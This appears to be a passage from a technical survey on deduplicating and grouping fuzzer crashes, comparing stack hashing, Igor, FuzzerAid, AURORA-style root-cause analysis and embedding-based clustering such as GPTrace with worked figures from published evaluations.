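Klees and colleagues measured the errors on cxxfilt, where they already knew which bug caused almost every crash. They had 57,142 crashing inputs from 24-hour runs of AFL and AFLFast, and AFL's rule had counted all of them as unique. The newest build still crashed on 98 of these inputs. The other 57,044 came from nine bugs, an average of more than 6,000 "unique" crashes per bug.

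For the stack hashes they took the top three frames of each ASan trace. They counted 595 hashes for the nine bugs, which is 66 times too many. The overcount was very uneven:

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Found only with this bug | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 228 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 343 | 19 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 119 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 4 | 11 |
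| F | 232 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

All 568 inputs for bug H had the same hash, which is ideal. Bug B had 362 hashes, so an engineer who saw only the hashes might have expected hundreds of bugs instead of one. Bugs D and E had about the same number of inputs, but D had ten times as many hashes.

Bug G is the more serious failure. Two inputs triggered it, and both of their hashes also appeared with other inputs. A tool that keeps only the first input for each hash would have lost G unless one of those two came first.

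The totals for coverage and stack hashing aren't directly comparable. AFL applied its coverage rule separately in each run, so near-identical crashes could count as unique again in every run, while the stack hashes were deduplicated across all runs. Within a single run, Klees and colleagues give a rough figure of 500 coverage-unique crashes for a bug, compared with about 46 stack hashes. Stack hashing is still much better, but by a factor of about ten, rather than the factor of about a hundred between the totals.

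They also report that about 16 per cent of the hashes were shared between labels. The table gives that figure if a hash counts once for every bug it appears with (96 shared entries out of 591). If each hash counts only once, at most about 10 per cent are shared, because every shared hash appears under at least two labels. For the same reason, the overcount is nearer to 60 times than to 66. Neither correction improves the result for bug G.

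The result is better for triage than an overcount of 60 suggests, because eight of the nine bugs had at least one hash of their own. A person who opened one input per hash would have read fewer than 600 inputs instead of 57,142. They would have been certain to see those eight bugs and, with luck, would have seen G too.

The experiment can't show how many bugs AFL's rule loses, because all of the inputs had already passed that rule. Any bug whose crashes AFL had discarded as duplicates would be missing from the data.

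It is also a 2018 experiment on one program, and Klees and colleagues call it an open question whether other programs behave the same way. They cite van Tonder and colleagues, who also found that both methods overcount. That study used different programs, but its crashes were made by altering one known crashing input. The data from Jiang and colleagues suggest that the size of the error varies a lot. The audio tool SoX had 8 distinct full stacks for 4 bugs, while xmllint had 901 for 8. The factor of 66 therefore can't be used to estimate the number of bugs in another program from its count of stack hashes.

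### Firmware without a sanitizer

Stack hashes work best when the program stops close to the bug, which sanitizers are designed to make it do. Many small devices run monolithic firmware, a single program that controls the hardware without an operating system, and it usually lacks such protection. *FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) describes how both kinds of error arise in such firmware.

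Interrupts cause overcounting. An interrupt is a hardware signal that makes the processor pause its current work and run a special function, the handler. The handler's frames then lie on top of those already on the stack. In Duong and colleagues' example, the same bug crashes the program in the handler twice, but the second interrupt arrives slightly later, when the program has entered one more function. The two stacks differ, so the tool reports two unique crashes. Hashing only the handler's own frames would avoid this particular split. Coverage profiles have the same problem, since the program has also executed more code by the time the later interrupt arrives.

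The undercounting example comes from a real firmware image named Gateway. Two buffers, `dataBuffer` and `pinState`, lie near each other in memory, and the program can write past the end of either one. Both overflows can overwrite the same stored function address, `uart_handler[1]`. The program crashes only later, when it tries to call the function at that address, and it crashes at the same place whichever buffer overflowed.

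Fuzzware, a firmware fuzzer, identifies a crash by the current instruction and the current function's return address. These two bugs share both, so Fuzzware would merge them. A longer stack trace wouldn't help if the code that overflowed the buffer had already finished. ASan would normally stop an ordinary program at the bad write, so the two stacks would differ.

Because of such cases, the developers of several leading firmware fuzzers sort their crashes by hand. Duong and colleagues call this slow and error-prone. They propose checking trigger conditions like Magma's while replaying the saved inputs, and have written 313 such conditions for 61 firmware images. This works well for comparing fuzzers on known bugs, but a team that has just found its first crashes has no conditions to check.

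### How researchers count bugs now

Klees and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing papers in 2018 and found that seven removed duplicate crashes by coverage profile and seven by stack hash. They advised researchers to measure fuzzers against known bugs instead. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) checked whether researchers had followed such advice by reading 150 papers, chosen at random from 289 that leading conferences had published between 2018 and 2023.

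In 107 of the 150 papers (71 per cent), researchers compared fuzzers by the bugs they found or rediscovered, and in 115 they used some form of code coverage. But 91 papers used no standard benchmark, and only six used Magma. Outside a benchmark with known bugs, researchers have to decide which crashes count as separate bugs, so the number of "bugs found" in a paper can depend on a stack hash.

Many researchers count CVEs instead, which at least requires someone to report each bug. In the sample, 59 papers claimed 662 CVEs between them. Schloegel and colleagues looked up 339 of these and found that developers had acknowledged 145. Another 37 were invalid, including 18 duplicates. Maintainers had ignored 69, and the details of the remaining 88 were not yet public.

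Eighteen duplicates out of 339 is a far smaller error than cxxfilt's 66 hashes per bug. The true number of duplicates may be higher, since nobody had sorted the ignored reports and the unpublished ones couldn't be checked. The figure also leaves out the work maintainers did to identify the duplicates. Counting CVEs moves part of the triage from the researchers to the people who receive the reports, and one maintainer complained of "fuzzer fake CVEs".

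### When a stack hash is enough

A stack hash is still the right first step in most campaigns, because it takes very little computation and can group a crash as soon as it happens. The best number of stack frames to hash depends on the team's goals.

To set aside exact repeats, a tool should compare whole stacks, including line numbers. Different bugs rarely share a full stack, so this step is unlikely to lose a bug. Jiang and colleagues group crashes by full stack before running their own, slower analysis, and keep up to 50 of the most varied inputs for each stack instead of one. For a first impression of where a program is failing, grouping by the function names in about three frames gives a shorter list.

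Some signs suggest that N is too small, or that the tool is keeping the wrong frames:

- One bucket contains most of the crashes, and its frames have names such as `abort` or `panic`. gsvelto, in *mozcrash.py doesn't ignore some inlined functions in panic stacks*, describes an extreme case at Mozilla. The script failed to skip some of Rust's error-handling frames and never looked past the ninth frame, so every crash got the same signature.
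- The sanitizer reports in one bucket name different kinds of error, or memory that different parts of the program requested.
- Some inputs in a bucket still crash after an engineer has fixed the bug.

Other signs suggest that N is too large:

- Many buckets have the same top frames and differ only further down, or differ only in how often one function calls itself.
- The number of buckets keeps rising with the number of inputs, although the functions at the top of the stacks are no longer new.
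- One fix stops the crashes in many buckets at once.

Anyone who has saved the full traces can recompute the hashes for several values of N without running the program again. If three frames and seven give nearly the same number of buckets, the choice of N matters little. If the number jumps, it helps to compare two traces that match in the first three frames, starting at the frame where they diverge. A different caller there suggests one bug reached by two routes, but it can also indicate two separate bugs, as with `format` and `trim`.

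Some campaigns show signs of both splitting one bug across many hashes and merging different bugs under one hash. In cxxfilt, hashing three stack frames produced 362 hashes for bug B, while bug G had no hash of its own. Hashing more frames (a larger N) might have separated G, but it could only have split B further. A smaller N would have reduced the number of hashes for B, but it could not have separated G.

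## Grouping crashes by root cause

A stack hash misses faulty code that finished running before the crash, so other methods use more information from the run. Some compare the code that ran before each crash, and others change the program or its data and check whether the crash disappears. These methods can take minutes or hours per crash.

### A crash traced back by hand

Blazytko, Schlögel and colleagues, in *AURORA*, describe a crash in mruby, an interpreter for the programming language Ruby. A script of two lines is enough to trigger it:

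```
NotImplementedError = String
Module.constants
```

The crash happens as follows:

1. The first line makes `NotImplementedError`, the name of an error type, refer to ordinary text strings.
2. The second line calls a function that mruby doesn't implement. To report this, mruby creates a `NotImplementedError` object, which is now a string.
3. An error-handling function receives the object, assumes that it is an error, and attaches the message "Module.constants not implemented", which is 32 characters long.
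4. The function then looks for a table that every error object contains. Where an error object stores the table's address, a string stores the length of its text.
5. The function therefore tries to read memory at address 32, and mruby crashes.

This bug is a type confusion. The developers fixed it by adding a type check, but it is hard to tell from the crash where that check was missing. The number 32 comes from the code that creates strings, which is correct. ASan doesn't help because the type confusion causes no earlier memory error for it to detect. An expert needed several days to find the bug.

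The same bug can also crash mruby at a later point, if the script uses `Hash` (a lookup table) instead of `String`. Jiang and colleagues give a simpler example from PHP, CVE-2018-14883, where a pointer holds an illegal address and the format of the data determines which function uses the pointer. In their data, this bug has 13 crash locations and 50 different full stacks.

Blazytko and colleagues also counted the instructions that programs executed between the point where the developers fixed the bug and the crash. The average was 197 for a bug in the forensics tool Sleuthkit, while the maximum for a bug in the terminal program screen was more than 28 million.

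### How Igor prepares the crashes

Jiang and colleagues built Igor on the idea that all crashes from one bug share the part of the run that triggers it. Much of the remaining code has nothing to do with the bug, so Igor tries to remove it before comparing the crashes:

1. Group the inputs by full stack and keep up to 50 varied inputs for each stack.
2. Shrink each input with afl-tmin, AFL's minimizing tool.
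3. Fuzz each shrunken input again, looking for versions that execute less code but still crash at the same location.
4. Record each run and turn it into a graph.
5. Measure how similar each pair of graphs is.
6. Cluster the inputs by similarity.

Step 3 is necessary because a smaller input does not always produce a shorter run. On x509, a program for reading security certificates, afl-tmin shortened the inputs for one bug by 41 per cent on average but reduced the edges they executed by only 5 per cent. For a bug in a PDF tool, it shortened the inputs by 82 per cent, yet 15 per cent of them executed more edges than before. This may be because deleting bytes damages the file's structure, and the program then runs extra code to report or repair the damage.

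The fuzzer in step 3 reverses AFL's usual goal. It keeps a changed input only if the program still crashes and the run became simpler in some way. For example, the run may avoid an edge it executed before, even if it executes new ones elsewhere, or it may execute some edges fewer times and none more often, which shortens loops. Accepting some new edges helps the fuzzer get past a point where no small change makes the run strictly simpler. At the end, it selects the input that executes the fewest edges among those that crash at the original location.

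This final condition is meant to stop the fuzzer from switching to a different bug. Crash location is a poor guide for comparing unrelated inputs, but this condition only compares an input with its own descendants. Jiang and colleagues checked the results against the developers' patches. About 2 per cent of the fuzzing queues contained an input that triggered a different bug, but none of the selected inputs did.

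### Comparing two runs as graphs

Igor records the basic blocks (stretches of code without jumps) that the program executes. Each block becomes a node in a control-flow graph, and an edge connects two blocks if one ran directly after the other. Igor leaves out shared libraries and the code that the sanitizer runs after the crash. A loop produces the same graph whether it runs ten times or ten thousand times, so differences in repetition no longer make two crashes look unrelated.

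Igor compares graphs with the Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel. Each node starts with its block's address as its label. In each round, every node gets a new label made from its own label and those of its neighbours. The kernel then counts how many labels two graphs have in common over all rounds.

Suppose run 1 executes blocks A, B, C and D in that order. Run 2 executes the same blocks in the order A, C, B, D, and run 3 executes A, B, C and E. After one round, the labels are:

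| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting labels | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, E |
| New labels, with neighbours in brackets | A(B), B(A,C), C(B,D), D(C) | A(C), B(C,D), C(A,B), D(B) | A(B), B(A,C), C(B,E), E(C) |
| Labels shared with run 1 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Similarity to run 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

A comparison of the executed blocks alone would treat runs 1 and 2 as identical. The kernel gives run 3 a higher similarity to run 1, because both begin with the same sequence. Further rounds include more distant neighbours. In general, for graphs G and H:

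```
k(G, H)    = sum over all labels of:  (count in G) × (count in H)
similarity = k(G, H) / √( k(G, G) × k(H, H) )
```

The kernel gives no extra weight to the faulty block, so two bugs in small branches of an otherwise identical run produce very similar graphs. Removing unrelated code makes the difference between the branches a larger part of each graph.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Igor's clustering method needs to know the number of clusters in advance, which in a live campaign nobody does. Igor therefore tries every number from 2 to 16 and keeps the result with the best silhouette score. For a single input, let a be its average distance to the other inputs in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster:

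```
silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)
```

An input with a = 0.1 and b = 0.5 scores 0.8. A negative score means the input is closer to another cluster than to its own. Igor averages the scores over all inputs. Because the clustering with the highest average can still group several bugs together, Igor runs the clustering twice for programs with more than 20 different full stacks.

### What Igor achieved

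Jiang and colleagues sampled 5,531 inputs, from ten programs with 39 bugs, out of their 254,000 crashing inputs. Igor grouped the sample into 48 clusters. The table compares this result with the one they got when they skipped the fuzzing in step 3. The F-measure is in per cent.

| Program | Bugs | Clusters without step 3 | Clusters with step 3 | F-measure without | F-measure with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
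| pdfimages | 3 | 2 | 3 | 87 | 100 |
| pdftoppm | 3 | 2 | 2 | 79 | 80 |
| tiffcp | 5 | 17 | 6 | 77 | 99 |
| xmllint | 8 | 4 | 14 | 77 | 77 |
| char2svg | 5 | 6 | 8 | 71 | 79 |
| Five others | 15 | 15 | 15 | 98–100 | 98–100 |
| Total | 39 | 46 | 48 | | |

The totals are close to 39 both with step 3 (48) and without it (46), but the grouping without step 3 is much worse on tiffcp. Step 3 clearly improved the F-measure on three of the ten programs and barely changed it on the others.

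On xmllint, however, step 3 brought an improvement that the F-measure does not reflect. Purity rose from 72 to 96 per cent, while inverse purity fell from 95 to 67. Someone who reads one input per cluster would read ten more inputs but would be less likely to miss a bug.

On pdftoppm, Igor had the opposite problem and merged two of the three bugs, while hashing only the top stack frame separated all three perfectly. Igor also separated them perfectly when Jiang and colleagues set the number of clusters to three, so the graphs contained enough information and the error came from using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters. On char2svg, however, using the true number of bugs reduced purity from 100 to 86 per cent, because the three surplus clusters had kept different bugs apart.

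The fuzzing in step 3 takes 15 minutes per input, or about 1,383 CPU-hours for 5,531 inputs. One of the experiment's 40-core servers could do this in about a day and a half. Without sampling, 254,000 inputs would take about 63,500 CPU-hours. Jiang and colleagues point out that the 1,383 CPU-hours are less than 0.3 per cent of the 58.7 CPU-years spent finding the crashes. The share would be much larger for a campaign that ran for only a weekend on one server.

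These are the results of Igor's own developers, and a later independent test appears in the next section.

### Where Igor fails

Igor can't return a single cluster, because the silhouette score compares each cluster with another one. It therefore splits the crashes even if they all come from one bug. As a safeguard, if Igor finds more clusters than there are distinct full stacks, it refers the user to the groups by full stack. This wouldn't help with the PHP bug above, because the safeguard would apply only if Igor returned more than 50 clusters.

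Jiang and colleagues say they have never seen a campaign produce hundreds of inputs for only one bug. But four of the 14 programs in their collection had only one CVE, and they excluded these from the main test. Such campaigns could also become common late in a project, when developers have fixed all but one bug.

Igor is also weak on rare bugs, such as the one it lost in libtiff. Only when a crash location has few inputs does Igor raise the number to at least 50, by running AFL in its crash mode, which changes a crashing input and keeps the versions that still crash. A rare bug that crashes at the same location as a common one therefore gets no extra inputs, although grouping is most likely to lose that kind of bug.

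### Shrinking the program instead of the input

*FuzzerAid* (Joshy and Le, 2022) shortens the program and leaves the input unchanged. The tool runs the program on one crashing input and collects the functions that are used. It compiles these into a smaller program, then removes statements as long as the input still causes the same failure at the same place. The result, called a fault signature, is a program that contains the bug and the code needed to reach it. For a null-pointer bug in the web browser w3m, the tool reduced 80,000 lines to fewer than 100.

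The tool then runs the other crashing inputs on this small program. Inputs that cause the failure join the group, and an input that fits no existing signature gets a new one. Joshy and Le demonstrate this with two crashes that have identical stacks. In one, the program uses a pointer after releasing its memory, and in the other it uses a pointer it never set. The first crash's signature contains the release and the branch that leads to it. The second input takes a different branch, so it doesn't crash the small program and gets its own signature.

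A signature covers only some of the routes to a bug, so one bug can have several signatures. The tool finally merges signatures that share many statements and produce similar stacks. This step again relies on stack similarity and has the same risks.

Joshy and Le tested the tool on 3,020 crashes from 15 bugs in four C projects. It grouped 2,995 of them correctly and put none in the wrong group. They report "17 (+2)" groups, compared with 40 for the best of the fuzzers' own methods. The test covered fewer bugs than Igor's, and the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

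The method needs source code that a tool can cut apart and recompile. Creating signatures takes most of the work, since testing another input only requires running a small program. The total work should therefore depend mainly on the number of signatures, whereas Igor's depends on the number of inputs it keeps.

### Grouping crashes by the patch that stops them

The patch test from the labelling procedure can also work without the developers' fixes if a tool generates the patches. In *Semantic Crash Bucketing* (2018), van Tonder and colleagues generate approximate fixes for common kinds of error and group the crashes that the same fix stops. These fixes only have to stop the right crashes, so they don't need to be good enough to release. A fix for a null pointer, for example, could be a check that ends the program before it uses the pointer.

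A check placed directly before the crash stops every crash at that line, whatever the cause, so grouping crashes by that check gives the same result as grouping them by location. A check closer to the flaw would separate the bugs, but the tool would first have to find the flaw. Joshy and Le describe patch-based methods as more precise than stack hashes but often limited to certain types of crash.

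Holmes and Groce (2020) make many small, less targeted changes to a program and see which failures each one stops. In Jiang and colleagues' summary, two failures that disappear with the same change probably have the same cause. This method requires many builds and test runs, but nobody has to specify what a fix for each type of error looks like.

Language-model agents can write more specific patches, as they do in PatchIsland, and this makes their analysis easier to check. A system can test a patch on the inputs that caused two different crashes, whereas a person has to judge whether a written explanation of one crash also applies to the other.

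### Working backwards from a memory dump

A fuzzing crash comes with the input that triggered it, but a crash on a user's computer may leave only a memory dump, a copy of the program's memory at the moment of failure. RETracer (Cui et al., 2016) works backwards from such a dump to identify which function on the stack contributed to the crash. It starts with the value that caused the crash, such as an invalid address, and reverses the preceding instructions to find where that value came from.

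Ge, Zheng and colleagues explain in *OptRCA* that RETracer can recover only an approximate history and some of the earlier values, because a dump doesn't record which path the program took. REPT, a later tool, adds a record of that path, which the processor makes while the program runs. Recording every instruction would give more detail, but Jiang and colleagues warn that such traces can exceed several hundred gigabytes even for simple programs.

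More complete records don't solve the mruby case. No data passes from the missing check to the crash, so following the number 32 backwards leads to the code that created the string, and that code is correct. These tools are most useful when nobody can reproduce the crash, whereas a fuzzer's owner can run the input again and compare it with others.

### Explaining one crash from its near misses

AURORA, a tool by Blazytko and colleagues, tries to explain a single crash. It runs AFL's crash mode on the crashing input for two hours, or 12 hours for complex formats such as program code, and saves both the crashing and non-crashing variants. It then records each variant's run and looks for a condition that is true only in the runs that crash. For the mruby bug, a useful condition is that the object's type number is below 17 at a certain instruction, which distinguishes strings (16) from error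 objects (18).

AURORA tests around 1,000 conditions per instruction and scores each one by how often it predicts the outcome wrongly:

```
error = ½ × (wrong crashes / all crashes + wrong non-crashes / all non-crashes)
score = 2 × |error − 0.5|
```

In an invented example with 100 crashing and 400 non-crashing inputs, a condition misclassifies 5 of the crashing inputs and 20 of the others. Its error is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05 and its score is 0.9, just enough for AURORA to keep it. Averaging the two error rates prevents the larger set from dominating the score. A condition that is never true would be right for 80 per cent of inputs, but its error would be ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5 and its score 0.

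Many conditions after the flaw also predict the crash, because the flaw's effects spread through the program. AURORA therefore sorts conditions with equal scores by when they occur, earliest first. The analyst reads down the list until a condition points to the flaw.

Blazytko and colleagues tested this on 25 bugs. They excluded one because its fix rewrote 500 lines and had no single location. For half of the other 24, an analyst would read at most five lines of source code before reaching the location of the fix. The analyst would read 15 lines for the mruby bug and 141 for a type confusion in Python. Tracing took about 50 minutes on average, in addition to the hours of fuzzing, and some bugs took up to 17 hours in total.

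The result depends on how varied the altered inputs are. The main example in *BENZENE*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, is a PHP script in which an image has one colour, so the program requests too small a buffer and writes past its end. A similar script that doesn't crash would need many more valid calls that add colours, and a fuzzer that changes bytes at random is unlikely to produce one.

The tool Benzene changes the number of colours while the program is running, just before the program requests the buffer, so the program gets a larger buffer and finishes normally. Benzene makes many such changes and prioritizes runs that avoid the crash but otherwise execute nearly the same code. Setting the image's width to zero also prevents the crash, but only because the program skips the loop with the bad write. Changing the number of colours is a better clue to the root cause because the program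 still runs that loop.

Benzene listed the root cause among its first 50 conditions for 56 of 60 vulnerabilities. Of 46 that both tools could process, Benzene succeeded on 44 and AURORA on 29. This may understate AURORA's ability, because Park and colleagues gave its fuzzer at most six hours per bug, and they attribute 12 of AURORA's 17 failures to too few useful non-crashing runs. Benzene failed on the mruby bug from the start of this section, which AURORA solved, but it was much faster, averaging 26 minutes against AURORA's three and a half hours.

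Ge and colleagues (2025) keep AURORA's approach but change how it fuzzes. They found that in large programs, AFL's crash mode produces many crashes from other bugs, which makes it harder to find a condition that explains the original crash. Their tool, OptRCA, spends more time on inputs that resemble the original crash and keeps far fewer non-crashing inputs. They report that it is 65 per cent more accurate and 61 per cent more efficient than AURORA on more than 20 CVEs. Like Igor's developers, they concluded that searching for new code is the wrong goal when studying a crash a fuzzer has already found.

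### Using an explanation to group other crashes

AURORA, Benzene and OptRCA take one crash and list possible causes, but they don't determine whether two crashes share a bug. Igor clusters crashes by bug without explaining what went wrong.

Blazytko and colleagues suggest using root-cause explanations to group crashes. A tool would pick a random crash, find its root-cause condition and check that condition on all the other crashes. It would group the crashes that meet the condition, then repeat the process with the rest. They did not test this method. AURORA chooses conditions that separate crashing runs from non-crashing ones, not one bug from another, so a condition could also be true for a second bug that passes through the same instruction. The tool would then put both bugs in one group.

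It is safer to group the crashes first and then explain one or two from each group. At the average speeds Park and colleagues measured, explaining one crash from each of Igor's 48 clusters would take about 21 hours with Benzene and 170 hours with AURORA. Explaining all 5,531 sampled inputs with AURORA would take more than 19,000 hours. A cluster may contain two bugs if two of its crashes have clearly different explanations. When crashes from two clusters have the same explanation, a developer can try one fix on both.

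## Clustering crash reports with language-model embeddings

Igor fuzzes each input for 15 minutes. A stack hash takes almost no time, but it treats two traces that differ in one frame as unrelated. A third approach measures how similar two crash reports are, using only the stack trace and the sanitizer report.

### Scoring the similarity of two stack traces

Older tools score similarity with a hand-written formula. Savidov and Fedotov (2021), in *Casr-Cluster*, describe a tool that looks for frames that appear in both traces in the same order. Each matching frame adds a weight that depends on its positions i and j in the two traces:

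```
weight = e^( −0.13 × |i − j| − 0.04 × min(i, j) )
```

Matches near the top of the stack count more, and so do matches at similar depths. The tool scales the total to between 0 and 1 and merges groups only if every pair of crashes in the merged group has a similarity of at least 0.7.

In the earlier example, crashes 1 and 2 share the faulty function `format`, while crash 3 involves `trim`. Hashing all five frames puts each crash in its own group. If a tool instead applies the formula to function names and divides each total by the score of a trace compared with itself, crashes 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.81, and crash 3 has a similarity of 0.61 to each of them. A threshold of 0.7 therefore groups the crashes correctly.

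Casr-Cluster itself is stricter because it compares the exact position of each call in the code. If `main` calls `f` and `g` from different places, the two `main` frames don't match either, so the similarity of crashes 1 and 2 drops to 0.62 and the tool separates them. Savidov and Fedotov note that their constants work better for long traces.

The tool reportedly reduced 1,880 crash reports from eight libraries to 253 distinct traces and 154 clusters, although the figures given for the individual libraries add up to 254 and 145. The clusters weren't checked against known bugs, so the test doesn't show that they are right. Comparing every pair of reports is also slow. The 763 reports from the PDF library Poppler took almost 15 minutes, although only 29 of them had distinct traces. Removing exact repeats took about a second, so it makes sense to do that first.

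### From text to vectors

An embedding is a list of numbers, also called a vector, that a language model computes from a text. Developers train embedding models to give similar texts vectors that lie close together. If a stack trace gains one frame, most of its text stays the same, so its vector usually changes only a little, and nobody has to write a formula that specifies which differences matter.

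But crash reports with similar text can have different causes. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) shows two reports from Eclipse, a programming tool, that have the same error type, the same top frame and 27 identical frames in a row. People had assigned them to different bugs, and the frames that distinguish them are directly below the top one. Two other reports differ by one inserted frame but share a bug. A good tool has to notice the few different frames in the first pair and ignore the inserted frame in the second.

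### How GPTrace groups crashes

GPTrace, which Herter and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, works as follows:

1. Rerun each input and record its stack trace and ASan report. If a frame repeats, keep only the topmost copy, since some traces contain thousands.
2. Prepare three texts: the full trace, a shorter trace without the values passed to each function, and the ASan report without its own stack trace and memory map. Discard exact repeats.
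3. Compute a vector for each text. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large returns 3,072 numbers, of which GPTrace keeps the first 64. The model's training concentrates the most important information there, and clustering works better on short vectors.
4. Scale each of the three vectors to length 1, add them, and scale the sum to length 1.
5. Cluster the crashes by the distances between these sums.
6. Repeat the clustering with different distance thresholds and choose one result.

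The scaling in step 4 keeps one text from dominating the others, and the addition strengthens features that appear in several texts. The shortened ASan report still includes the function and line of the bad access, so the crash location appears in all three texts and probably gets extra weight. This helps only if the program crashes near the bug.

Step 5 uses HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions of points separated by emptier space. In effect, it links any two crashes whose distance is below a limit, then raises the limit so that small groups merge until only one is left. It records these merges and favours groups that survive over a wide range of limits, so users don't have to specify the number of clusters. However, a group can form a chain in which neighbours are similar but the two ends have little in common. Casr-Cluster avoids this by checking every pair.

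GPTrace accepts clusters of two crashes and counts a crash that fits no other cluster as its own, because some bugs have only one crashing input. These settings tend to produce many tiny clusters. The threshold in step 6 limits this by setting a distance below which HDBSCAN stops splitting groups.

To choose the threshold, GPTrace first keeps up to ten results whose cluster validity is within 20 per cent of the best. This score is high when clusters are dense and well separated. Of these, it keeps the results whose persistence, the range of distances over which the clusters survive, is within 20 per cent of the highest. It then picks the result with the fewest clusters. Here is an invented example:

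| Result | Validity | Persistence | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 40 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 22 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.45 | 12 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.90 | 3 |

GPTrace excludes D because its validity is below 0.72 and A because its persistence is below 0.40. It then chooses C over B because C has fewer clusters.

This last rule favours undercounting. Herter and colleagues defend it by arguing that a bug missed in one round of fixing will probably turn up in a later one. That is reasonable for common bugs, but a bug as rare as cxxfilt's bug G may not turn up again for a long time.

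### The comparison with three other tools

Herter and colleagues tested GPTrace on about 327,000 crashes from 14 programs with 50 bugs, using the collection that Igor's developers had labelled. They compared it with Igor, with Crashwalk, which hashes the whole stack, and with DeFault, which groups crashes by the blocks of code most closely associated with crashing. DeFault's code isn't public, so they wrote their own version from the published description, and the original might perform better.

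In the table, purity, inverse purity and the F-measure are percentages averaged over programs. The other rows are derived from the results for each program.

| | GPTrace | DeFault | Crashwalk | Igor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 98 | 82 | 98 | 78 |
| Inverse purity | 94 | 97 | 69 | 83 |
| F-measure | 94 | 82 | 76 | 72 |
| F-measure without the four single-bug programs | 92 | 74 | 79 | 68 |
| Clusters in total | 75 | 28 | 1,213 | 40 |
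| Most bugs a reader could find from one input per cluster | 50 | 25 | 50 | 34 |

GPTrace and Crashwalk have the same average purity, so GPTrace's advantage is that it leaves 75 groups to read instead of 1,213. The program xmllint accounts for 825 of Crashwalk's groups. Crashwalk also hashes the whole stack, which splits bugs more than any other stack hash, so a hash of one or three frames would have been a stronger baseline.

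DeFault ranks second in average F-measure mainly because four programs have only one bug, and a tool that puts everything in one cluster gets a perfect score on those. Without those four programs, it scores lower than Crashwalk. For most of the other programs, it also made fewer clusters than there were bugs, so someone reading one input per cluster would miss at least half of the 50 bugs.

On tiffcp, GPTrace made six clusters for six bugs, but their purity was only 85 per cent. Crashwalk's purity was also 85 per cent, even though it only groups crashes with identical stacks. About 15 per cent of the inputs therefore had the same stack as inputs that trigger a more common bug, and a better comparison of stack traces can't separate them. Igor reached 89 per cent, probably because it also uses code that ran earlier.

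GPTrace's scores may be somewhat too high. Herter and colleagues use persistence as a criterion because they found clusterings with high persistence were closer to the true labels. If those labels came from the same 14 programs, the method had an advantage it won't have on new software.

### Why Igor scored lower than in its own test

In the test by Igor's developers, Jiang and colleagues, its F-measure averaged about 93 per cent over ten programs, compared with 72 per cent here. The choice of programs explains little of this difference. On the eight programs with several bugs that appear in both tests, the average fell from 92 to 65 per cent. Only the test here included programs with a single bug, but Igor's average is even lower without them.

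The bugs also differed between the two tests. Igor's F-measure fell from 100 to 51 on SoX with MP3 files, which had four bugs in the first test and seven in the second. But it also fell from 98 to 56 on tiff2pdf, which had three bugs in both tests.

The two teams may also have run Igor differently. Programs with many distinct stacks need a second round of clustering, and Jiang and colleagues advise users to review the first result by hand. In their test, Igor made 14 clusters for xmllint and eight for char2svg, but in the later test it made only four and three. Skipping the second round in the later test could have caused this drop, though this is an inference. It wouldn't explain the result for tiff2pdf, which had too few distinct stacks in the first test to need a second round.

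Another problem with comparing Igor and GPTrace is that the two tools can't have been working on the same mix of inputs. Purity can never be lower than the share of inputs that belong to the most common bug, because putting every input in one cluster already gives that purity. On tiff2pdf, one version of GPTrace put everything in one cluster and had a purity of 93 per cent, while Igor's purity was 49 per cent. The same contradiction appears on pdftoppm (81 per cent for GPTrace and 65 for Igor) and xmllint (79 and 70).

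Herter and colleagues probably ran Igor on a sample. They put its fuzzing phase at nearly 4,000 CPU-hours, enough for about 16,000 inputs at 15 minutes each, not 327,000. Merging bugs lowers a tool's F-measure much more when no bug dominates the sample. The 22-point gap between GPTrace and Igor therefore partly reflects different data. Igor's developers ran one test of it and the developers of a competing tool ran the other, so neither test was neutral.

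### Eight bugs in one cluster

The XML tool xmllint was the hardest program for GPTrace. Its runs are long, and crashes from different bugs often differ only slightly. The scores below are percentages.

| Grouping | Clusters | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one cluster | 1 | 79 | 100 | 74 |
| GPTrace | 22 | 83 | 74 | 68 |
| Crashwalk | 825 | 84 | 18 | 28 |

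Putting all the inputs in a single cluster gives the highest F-measure because one bug accounts for 79 per cent of them. That bug contributes 0.79 × (2 × 0.79 / 1.79) = 0.70 to the score, and the other seven together add 0.04. But someone who opens one input from this cluster finds only one of the eight bugs.

With GPTrace's clusters, the same person opens 22 inputs. A purity above 79 means that at least one cluster has a different bug as its most common one, so they have a good chance of finding a second bug. The published scores don't show how many of the eight bugs they would find. Crashwalk's purity is only one point higher with 825 buckets, which suggests that the remaining bugs are hard to separate by stack trace.

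GPTrace's result on xmllint is also fragile. It produced a single cluster when Herter and colleagues left out either the shorter trace or the ASan report, used a simpler clustering algorithm, or switched to either of the two other embedding models they tried. Yet the average F-measure over all programs barely changed. One of the best averages, 95 per cent, came from using only the ASan report with its stack trace left in. A team that chose a version by its average score could therefore pick one that hides seven of xmllint's eight bugs. If a tool puts nearly all crashes in one cluster, it is worth comparing a few of the most different traces before trusting the result.

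### Training a model on known duplicates

GPTrace uses embedding models without further training. Al Mamun and colleagues instead train one on stack traces that people have already sorted. When a new crash report reaches a project, their tool, dedupT, ranks the existing groups by how likely they are to contain the same bug.

Training on pairs of traces moves the vectors of duplicates closer together and those of unrelated crashes further apart. A small classifier then learns to score pairs of reports. When a new report arrives, each existing group gets the highest score between that report and any report in the group. The training data is older than the test data, as it would be in practice.

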